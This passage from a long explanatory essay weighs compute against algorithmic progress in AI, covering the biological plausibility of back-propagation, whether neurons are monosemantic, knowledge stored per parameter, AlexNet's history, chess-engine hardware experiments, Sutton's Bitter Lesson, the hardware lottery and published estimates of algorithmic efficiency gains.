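The change to the first weight depends on the value of the second. If the second weight had been negative, the first would have had to fall. A computer can look up any weight, but signals cross most synapses in only one direction, so the strength of a later synapse is not available at an earlier one. A brain would need return connections whose strengths matched the forward ones, and neuroscientists have not found them. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. The brain would also have to store the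 original activity until the error signal came back, and send errors as precise positive and negative numbers.

Researchers have found ways around parts of this. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016), Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random connections. In the example above, a return strength of 0.5 would raise the first weight by 0.1 instead of 0.4, which is still the right direction. Random strengths often change weights in the wrong direction at first, but the forward weights gradually aligned with them, and the networks learned to recognize handwritten digits about as well as with back-propagation.

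The method did not scale well. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) found that it and several related methods did far worse than back-propagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) nearly closed that gap by letting the return connections learn to match the forward ones. Local rules may therefore be able to solve the matching problem, but this isn't evidence that brains solve it this way.

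Another approach, predictive coding, has each layer of neurons predict the activity of a neighbouring layer. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) showed that such a network can closely approximate back-propagation while changing each connection according to only the activity at its two ends. But the network's activity has to settle over many small steps before each change, so learning the same thing takes more computation on an ordinary computer.

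If brains cannot run back-propagation, the method is a good example of McCarthy's claim that engineers can build things evolution could not reach. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularize back-propagation, suggested in 2023 that it may be better than the brain's own learning method. He pointed out that GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections. But GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than any person could read. Back-propagation may be very good at storing knowledge in a limited number of connections but worse than the brain at learning from a few examples.

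### Whether each neuron has one job

The toy network of animals gave each concept its own unit, but until recently most researchers thought that real networks did not. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as "polysemantic", meaning they respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

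The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A network of 512 neurons has 130,816 such pairs, so it could represent many more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers trained other networks to untangle these combinations, but by 2025 different teams were getting different results from the same model.

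In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the evidence. The cat-and-car neuron detects pointed, V-like shapes, and also responds to foxes' faces. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Neurons that seemed to respond to a mixture of things had often started with just one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself".

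Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 tested a small version of the dispute between compute and architecture. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model's neurons were confusing because it had too few of them. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions split into separate neurons, but they did not jumble unrelated things together. That result fits Porter's complaint that limited memory leads to oversimplified representations, though Porter was discussing hand-designed systems.

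The 90% figure is less certain than it seems. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of neurons, but that was in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* that the two numbers are not directly comparable. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Much of the change therefore comes from better tools or a different standard. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata agrees that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activity is included.

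Other studies used stricter tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or a clearly dominant one, though some were mixed. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that researchers can trace a model's computations through its neurons as compactly as through the features that an untangling network extracts.

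*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic research programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron that rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once could still have different roles at different times. For example, one neuron in a Llama model helps produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

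They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So a neuron may have a recognizable function, but a fact such as who wrote a Gospel depends on a pattern across many neurons. This evidence suggests that weights per neuron approximate connections per concept better than parameters per vocabulary entry do, which lowers the estimate for the 31.7-billion-parameter model from about 195,000 to about 5,000.

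### How few connections are enough

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much language models can store by training them on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly. A well-trained model stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. This took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the model stored about half as much. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

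Landauer estimated that a person remembers 10^9 bits, which 500 million parameters could hold at 2 bits each. Byrnes's upper limit of 100 gigabytes would take 400 billion parameters. Models of both sizes exist, and even the larger has over 1,000 times fewer connections than a brain. If storing facts were the main requirement, a machine could manage with far fewer connections than a brain has. But the measurements do not cover reasoning or the ability to learn something new, and Nesov argued that extra connections may be useful for these.

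Many models also leave most of their weights unused for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many groups of neurons, called "experts", and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. The 31.7-billion-parameter model has 128 experts in each of these layers and uses six, plus one that is always on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the amount of computation depends on the parameters in use, while the amount of knowledge a model can store depends on the total. Its example is Mixtral 8x7B, which matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 while using 13 billion parameters per token. The largest model in the table below is Kimi K3, whose figures come from 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026).

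| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| 31.7-billion-parameter model (2026) | 31.7 billion | 3.3 billion | 10% |
| Solar Open 2 (2026) | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |

Mixture-of-experts models also resemble the brain in running only a few of their experts for each token, since few of the brain's neurons fire at any one moment. This saves computation but not memory, because the router may need any expert for the next token. Kimi K3's weights take about 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each, within the 1 to 100 terabytes that Porter expected a human-level machine to need. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, they would hold about 0.7 terabytes, just below that range.

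The model size needed to reach a given test score has fallen quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In 2022 that was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, or 142 times fewer. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared open models across several tests and estimated that the number of parameters needed for the same performance halves about every three and a half months, an almost 11-fold reduction each year.

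Those figures support the view that better methods can replace hardware, since running Phi-3-mini didn't require a bigger machine. But its developers trained it on about four times as much text as PaLM, some of it written by other language models, so training compute fell by less than model size. Small models can also do better on a popular test than in general use, because developers choose training data that resembles the test. The largest models have kept growing. Kimi K3 has about five times as many parameters as PaLM, though it uses only a fifth as many as PaLM for each token.

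## Whether old methods began to work once computers grew

Mahoney's side of the mailing-list argument would gain support if old methods began to work on new machines, and the history of neural networks is a good test of that. Evidence that new methods run well on old machines would support Gorelik's side. Chess is a good place to look for it because researchers can run a modern program at the speed of an old computer.

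### From back-propagation to AlexNet

In 1958 Rosenblatt warned that as a neural network gains connections, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) quotes him and estimates that computers became about 10 million times faster before researchers returned to networks with many layers in the late 2000s.

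Most of the methods were ready long before that. Back-propagation, which *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) says was invented in 1963, became widely known in 1986 and gave researchers a way to train the extra layers that the perceptron had lacked. Deep convolutional networks, which slide the same small detectors across a picture, date from 1982, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with back-propagation in 1989. Yet deep networks did not gain wide acceptance for another two decades.

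AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), changed many people's minds. It had 60 million parameters and learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.3 million labelled examples. In an email reproduced in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), LeCun wrote that its error rate in the 2012 ImageNet competition was about 15%, while everyone else's was about 25%. He called the method "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)" and credited the win to a very efficient GPU program, which let the team train a model in about a week and try many variations.

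| Ingredient | Late 1980s | AlexNet, 2012 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | back-propagation | back-propagation | nothing |
| Architecture | convolutional | convolutional | mostly size |
| Labelled pictures | far fewer | 1.3 million | data |
| Computer | about 1 MIPS | two gaming GPUs | compute |
| Output of each unit | an S-shaped curve | zero or the unit's total | a new method |
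| Guard against memorizing | no dropout | dropout | a new method |

AlexNet's two GPUs could together do about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s at their peak, roughly three million times as much as a researcher's 1-MIPS machine in the late 1980s. They took five to six days to train the network, so a 1-MIPS computer would have needed about 45,000 years. GPUs rarely reach their peak speed, which makes this estimate too high, but an old computer often needed several instructions for one FLOP, which offsets some of the error. Even so, training would have taken far too long for anyone to apply McCarthy's slow-run test.

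*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) quotes four reasons Geoffrey Hinton has given for the earlier failure of neural networks: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong "non-linearity", the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output.

Units in the 1980s usually converted their total input to an output using an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Back-propagation multiplies the error signal by the curve's slope at every layer, and the slope of one common version is never more than 1/4. Over the seven layers before AlexNet's output, that curve would shrink the signal to at most 1/16,384 of its size unless large weights made up for it. AlexNet's units instead output their total input if it was positive and zero otherwise. The slope is then 1 whenever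 a unit is active, so the signal does not fade in this way.

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize particular pictures. Memorizing was a real risk for AlexNet, which had about 46 parameters for every training picture. A much smaller network would have needed dropout less, so the technique was partly an adaptation to bigger computers.

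*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* counts the better starting weights, but not the new output rule, as evidence that ideas matter. Researchers had believed for theoretical reasons that the output must change smoothly, and the simpler rule's success is still hard to explain. Its discovery looks more like trial and error, which fast computers make easier. Anybody could have tried the rule in 1986, but there was probably little reason to replace the old curve, which shrinks the signal only about fourfold in a network with a single hidden layer.

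AlexNet therefore supports Moravec more than McCarthy. A team could not have trained it on a 1986 computer, even with every method known in 2012. By LeCun's description, a team with 2012 computers and the methods of 1989 would have had most of what it needed. But compute was not enough by itself, because training AlexNet also took 1.3 million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1986.

### New chess programs on old computers

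*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested whether better software could have made up for slow hardware. Hippke used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, which search through possible moves without a neural network. He limited how many positions it could search and simulated 10,000 matches against older programs and slower copies of itself. He then used benchmarks from old machines to convert each search speed to millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and an approximate year.

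Elo ratings rank chess players and programs by their results against one another. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. At 2019 computer speeds, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell to 2,850, the same as Kasparov's, when it ran at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100-megahertz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994, ran at 70 MIPS, so with the right program an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him.

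Moravec had estimated Deep Blue's computing power at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times what Stockfish needed. That comparison probably exaggerates the gain from software, since it treats hundreds of specialized chess chips as ordinary processors. Hippke compared Stockfish with the leading PC programs of each period and found a smaller gain, of two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years. The gain was smaller on the even slower 386 computers, and Hippke guessed that future programs would not raise it above three orders of magnitude.

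Hippke's experiment let Stockfish use 1 gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had. But a follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), notes that memory size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

The follow-up also reversed the test by giving an old program more compute. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so the results could not show how far behind it was. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that the old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster in those years, and an eightfold increase in compute closed 30% to 50% of the gap in ratings. By this measure, better algorithms accounted for the other 50% to 70%. Hippke had time to test only fast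 games, of 30 seconds or less.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano asked for experiments that run old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines. He wanted to separate programs that are simply better from programs that are better suited to bigger computers. The designers of old programs never planned for as much compute as new machines have, so comparing old and new programs on a new machine tends to overstate pure software progress.

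He also warned that modern programs contain knowledge that took large computers to produce. A contributor to the forum thread *Computer Chess Progress* similarly objected that Stockfish owes most of its strength to fine tuning and huge numbers of very fast test games, which nobody could have run on the hardware of 20 years earlier. Researchers who had only 486s might therefore never have developed the program, even though a 486 could have run it.

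Go shows this even more clearly. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a neural network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while considering just one line of play per move. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. In terms of the compute needed to play, this looks like a large advance in algorithms, but the network also had to be trained, which the commenter thought implausible on ordinary processors, let alone 20-year-old ones.

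### Progress in six fields

Grace found that in fields where people could measure progress, the gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

| Field | Progress | Part due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) | 5% to 15% a year in recent competitions | nearly all, because the hardware was almost constant |
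| Chess | about 50 Elo points a year over four decades | about half |
| Go | about one handicap stone a year over three decades | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year over two decades | unclear |
| Physics simulations | large increases in effective speed | about half |
| Mixed integer programming (an optimization method) | speed roughly doubled every year | all, in tests on the same hardware |
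| Machine learning | steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | not measured separately |

(The table has seven rows because Grace treated chess and Go as one field.)

In some cases algorithms contributed far more. According to one report that Grace quotes, hardware made simulations of magnetic materials 1,000 times faster between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms made them a further 10 million times faster. But its writers wanted to encourage funding for such simulations and probably chose striking examples. Grace warned that people tend to study fields where progress has been fast, and that whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than what matters. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* raises a similar concern and suggests that in sorting, file compression and compilers, algorithmic progress now matters little compared with hardware.

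The machine learning results soon looked out of date. In 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that most language and vision software levelled off well below human ability and then improved very slowly. Another researcher thought that programs for transcribing conversation were approaching a limit, with error rates of 20% to 50%. AI Impacts notes that nobody has updated Grace's findings for developments since 2013, and progress in machine learning then sped up. Running an old kind of network on a much faster machine did much to end the plateau, which could easily have been mistaken for a shortage of ideas.

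### The Bitter Lesson

Drawing on cases like these, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, and by a large margin.

Most computer chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won with massive search. The same thing happened about 20 years later in Go, where programs also had to learn by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some teams built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Statistical programs that did much more calculation beat them, and deep learning later used even more calculation and less built-in knowledge. In vision, researchers wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but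 neural networks that learned their own features later did much better.

Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because they planned as if their compute would stay constant. Suppose an expert's program scores 60 on any machine, while a learning program scores 30 today and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The learning program needs 1,000 times as much compute to catch up, which takes about 15 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. A researcher with a three-year grant should therefore build the expert's program, even though it is the wrong choice for the field.

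Thompson and colleagues explain why the expert's program does better at first. Suppose 100 details of an X-ray determine whether a patient has cancer. If radiologists know which details matter, a program can learn how to weigh them with little data or computation. A more flexible program has to find the right details itself among a huge number of possible ones. That takes vastly more computing, but the program can still succeed if the radiologists missed something. This supports Moravec's view that small computers led researchers to rely on built-in knowledge, though not necessarily on symbols.

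Sutton's essay recommends search and learning because they keep improving as compute grows, which is a claim about which algorithms to use. Sutton wrote that progress came when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Even with a faster computer, people would still have had to write Cyc's rules. Hippke took Sutton to mean that growth in compute matters by orders of magnitude and clever algorithms by a factor of two or less. The chess experiments would contradict that, since Stockfish and Deep Blue both relied on search and Stockfish searched far more efficiently, but Sutton's essay gives no such figures.

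*What Is Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2025) describes AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go world champion, as a hybrid. It searched through possible moves and used neural networks to estimate which ones were likely to win. Go needed those estimates, and Deep Blue's style of search on a bigger machine would have lacked the networks that made them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people were still building in knowledge, but had moved it into the design of networks, training methods and datasets. His main example was convolutional networks. Because an object can appear anywhere in a picture, their designers made them apply the same detectors everywhere. A detector for a patch of three by three pixels has nine weights, while learning it separately at each pixel of a 256 by 256 picture would require about 590,000.

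Brooks also thought that the networks of the time made mistakes because they lacked knowledge that people have. People know that stop signs are red and allow for changes in the light, but one network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. He argued that developers who fixed this by collecting and labelling more pictures would still be supplying human knowledge.

Brooks also objected to how much data, money and power networks required. They could need billions of examples, while children can learn from a handful. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. Chips were also no longer improving as fast as they had. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything that went into a solution, including human ingenuity.

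Brooks was right that AlexNet's success depended on human design. But Sutton had already allowed for convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", and wanted people to design methods of discovery instead of building in what they had already discovered. A convolutional network is designed to detect the same pattern anywhere in an image, but it has to learn what a cat looks like. One commenter on Brooks's post suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out only wrong answers.

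Later experience in vision favoured Sutton. Albanie spent months at Oxford designing specialized architectures for computer vision, and in early 2021 a simple system that used far more compute for its initial training did much better. Brooks's point about cost was stronger. Someone who can't afford the extra compute may still need the specialized design, and the simple system's total cost includes a great many chips.

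### The hardware lottery

Sutton treats compute mainly as a quantity that grows, but the kind of computer also matters. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it is no better than its rivals. An idea that doesn't suit the available machines can look like a failure for decades. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Other people rediscovered his main ideas a century later.

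For a long time, the available hardware suited neural networks poorly. A conventional processor works through instructions one after another and fetches data from memory through a narrow channel. That suits programs with complicated steps, but a neural network mostly repeats the same simple multiplication. GPUs do many multiplications at once because their makers designed them for graphics and games. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two conventional cores and four GPUs.

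Hooker explains the long success of symbolic AI in a similar way. Its rules and logical statements were easy to write in Lisp and Prolog, the languages that AI students had to learn. Researchers building neural networks had no convenient language until Matlab in 1992 and mostly wrote low-level code. The parallel computers of the 1980s might have helped, but Hooker says their designers favoured logic programming. Moravec's robot-mapping program did not suit the Connection Machine either.

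Hooker's argument broadens Porter's claim about the "small hardware mindset". If Hooker is right, researchers with plenty of memory will also favour whatever their machines do well, and may come to believe it is the best approach. Buying more of the same hardware would not correct that mistake. The argument also implies that FLOP/s is an incomplete measure of computing power, because the same chip can be fast for one algorithm and slow for another.

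The transformer suits GPUs unusually well, and it may owe some of its success to this hardware, which was first developed for video games. An LSTM processes a passage in order, so it cannot process the thousandth word until it has finished the first 999. During training, a transformer layer can process all 1,000 words together. A chip can then fetch each weight from memory once and use it for every word. At two FLOP per weight per word, that is 2,000 FLOP for each weight fetched, which keeps the chip's multipliers busy. Mahoney saw the same advantage in matrices in 2007.

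Search, the other method Sutton recommended, fits this hardware less well. Bennett notes that search tends to proceed step by step, while neural networks are easy to spread across many processors. Researchers today may prefer learning over search partly because learning suited the chips they happened to have.

Specialized chips could make such a preference harder to change. Capsule networks, designed to track how the parts of an object fit together, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers may lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly revises a whole passage instead of writing it one word at a time. This example is less convincing because many text diffusion models are transformers and also run on GPUs.

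Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea that failed would have succeeded on different hardware. When Hooker wrote, developing a next-generation chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so few people with an unusual algorithm could afford to build a chip to test it.

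## How much recent progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

Hippke could measure progress in chess software by running old and new programs at the same speed. The same test is far more expensive for language models, because it would require training an old design with a modern budget. Researchers have instead fitted formulas to published results, or run small experiments and extrapolated from them. Depending on the method, they conclude that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by about 10% to more than 90% a year.

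### Gains that grow with compute

Most of these estimates use the compute-equivalent gain, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines as a function of compute. If an old algorithm trained with C FLOP performs as well as a new one trained with C/f(C) FLOP, then f(C) is the new algorithm's gain at C. "Algorithm" here covers everything except compute, including the balance between model size and training data.

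The gain may differ from one budget to another. A language model's error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and it can only fall to a certain floor, because text is never fully predictable. Suppose the error above that floor is A × C^−a with the old algorithm and B × C^−b with the new one. A larger exponent means that extra compute reduces the error faster. The new algorithm matches the old one at a budget C′ where

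B × C′^−b = A × C^−a

Solving for C′ gives (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b), and dividing C by this gives the gain:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every budget. If a/b is 0.8, the improvement is scale-dependent. The gain grows as C^0.2, so a million times more compute multiplies it by 10^1.2, or about 16. An algorithm with a gain of 3 at the smaller budget would have a gain of about 48 at the larger one, even if nobody improved it.

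C in this formula is the old algorithm's budget. If C is instead the new algorithm's budget, the gain grows as C^(b/a − 1), so a million-fold increase in that budget raises the gain about 32-fold.

### A formula fitted to published results

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain a very large estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho's team had gathered results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text, and fitted a scaling law to them. In simplified form it was:

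error = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. The two exponential terms represent algorithmic progress. If g were 0.7, each parameter would count for twice as much each year as the year before. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so g and h together give how fast the compute-equivalent gain rises.

The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is nearly a threefold gain per year, which matches the rate Alexander used when he criticized Cotra's forecast.

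Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues calculated that algorithms had improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Actual compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. (Gundlach and colleagues describe the 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012 to 2023 and put the growth in compute at seven orders of magnitude.)

They also divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. Compute and data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared, and algorithms for 5% to 40%. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, the split was 81% to 19%.

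Nobody had observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, and the data did not contain even a 10,000-fold one. Ho and colleagues warned against assuming that modern methods could make a tiny model perform like a huge one. Their formula also counted better training text as algorithmic progress. And because compute budgets grew while algorithms improved, their effects were hard to separate.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms in any given year. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data because they can beat their rivals without it, the models trained on the most data tend to have the worst algorithms. The formula then attributes too little of the improvement to data and too much to the passage of time. If laboratories with better algorithms use more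 data, the error is in the opposite direction.

Whitfill thought the evidence suggested that Ho and colleagues had overestimated the rate of progress. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but in their fit it is about 0.04. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would become about six years and, because the rate compounds, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

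Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was moderate, estimates of a true gain of 45% a year ranged from 16.5% to 93%. An experiment avoids this bias because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets.

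### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
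| A newer rule for adjusting weights during training (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of representing word order | 1.44 |
| A newer output rule for the units | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the size of each weight change | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching from an LSTM to an early transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM. They suggest an analogy with a Model T engine, which would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Similarly, putting old components back into a modern transformer one at a time makes each new component look more valuable than it was.

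Published estimates for improvements the experiments did not test are twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including them brings the small-scale total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

They then looked for efficiency gains that grow with compute. They trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best results at each compute budget. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. The ratio of the two is 0.72, so the transformer's efficiency gain grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high error, and 29 times as efficient at a lower error that takes an LSTM about 100 times as much compute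 to reach.

A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. Most of the newer components therefore seem to help about equally at every scale, and the basic architecture is what benefits from bigger compute budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data also brings larger gains at larger scales. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. A developer with 100 times the compute who followed this advice would make the model about 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Following the older advice wastes more compute as budgets grow,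 because the model becomes larger relative to its data.

At the budget Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total comes to about 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total's logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the newer components | 2.6 | 12% |

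The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, a decade of algorithmic progress gave perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over the same period. Hippke had found a similar pattern in chess, where modern software gained less on a 386 than on a faster 486.

These results suggest that better algorithms can only partly replace hardware. The transformer was an advance, but most of its measured benefit appeared only because developers kept buying more compute. Researchers can also miss a good algorithm when they test it with too little compute, so finding one may require more.

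### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. The model sizes and the amount of training text imply that the largest runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude less than the 2023 budget. Over that range, small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

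The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The figure for balancing model size and training data assumes that developers had followed the older advice, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

Gundlach and colleagues found a total gain of 3,360-fold and put the remaining gap with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate at 6.5-fold. Better data or many small improvements might explain it. The gap looks larger over the same number of years, because the 22,000-fold gain built up over about nine years and the 3,360-fold gain covers eleven. If the compute needed halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be about 90,000-fold, or 28 times Gundlach and colleagues' total.

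Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. If developers trained mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year and changed nothing else, their measured algorithmic gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of about two. Both measurements would be correct, but only the comparison with the ordinary transformer would show whether anyone had recently found a better method.

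### Better algorithms or better data

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Progress of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that compute doesn't explain, because much of it comes from better training data.

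For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. Most of the newer collections drew on the same snapshots of the web, but their makers filtered them more carefully. The makers of the newest one chose pages with a program trained to predict which would improve a model.

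They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the roughly 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold.

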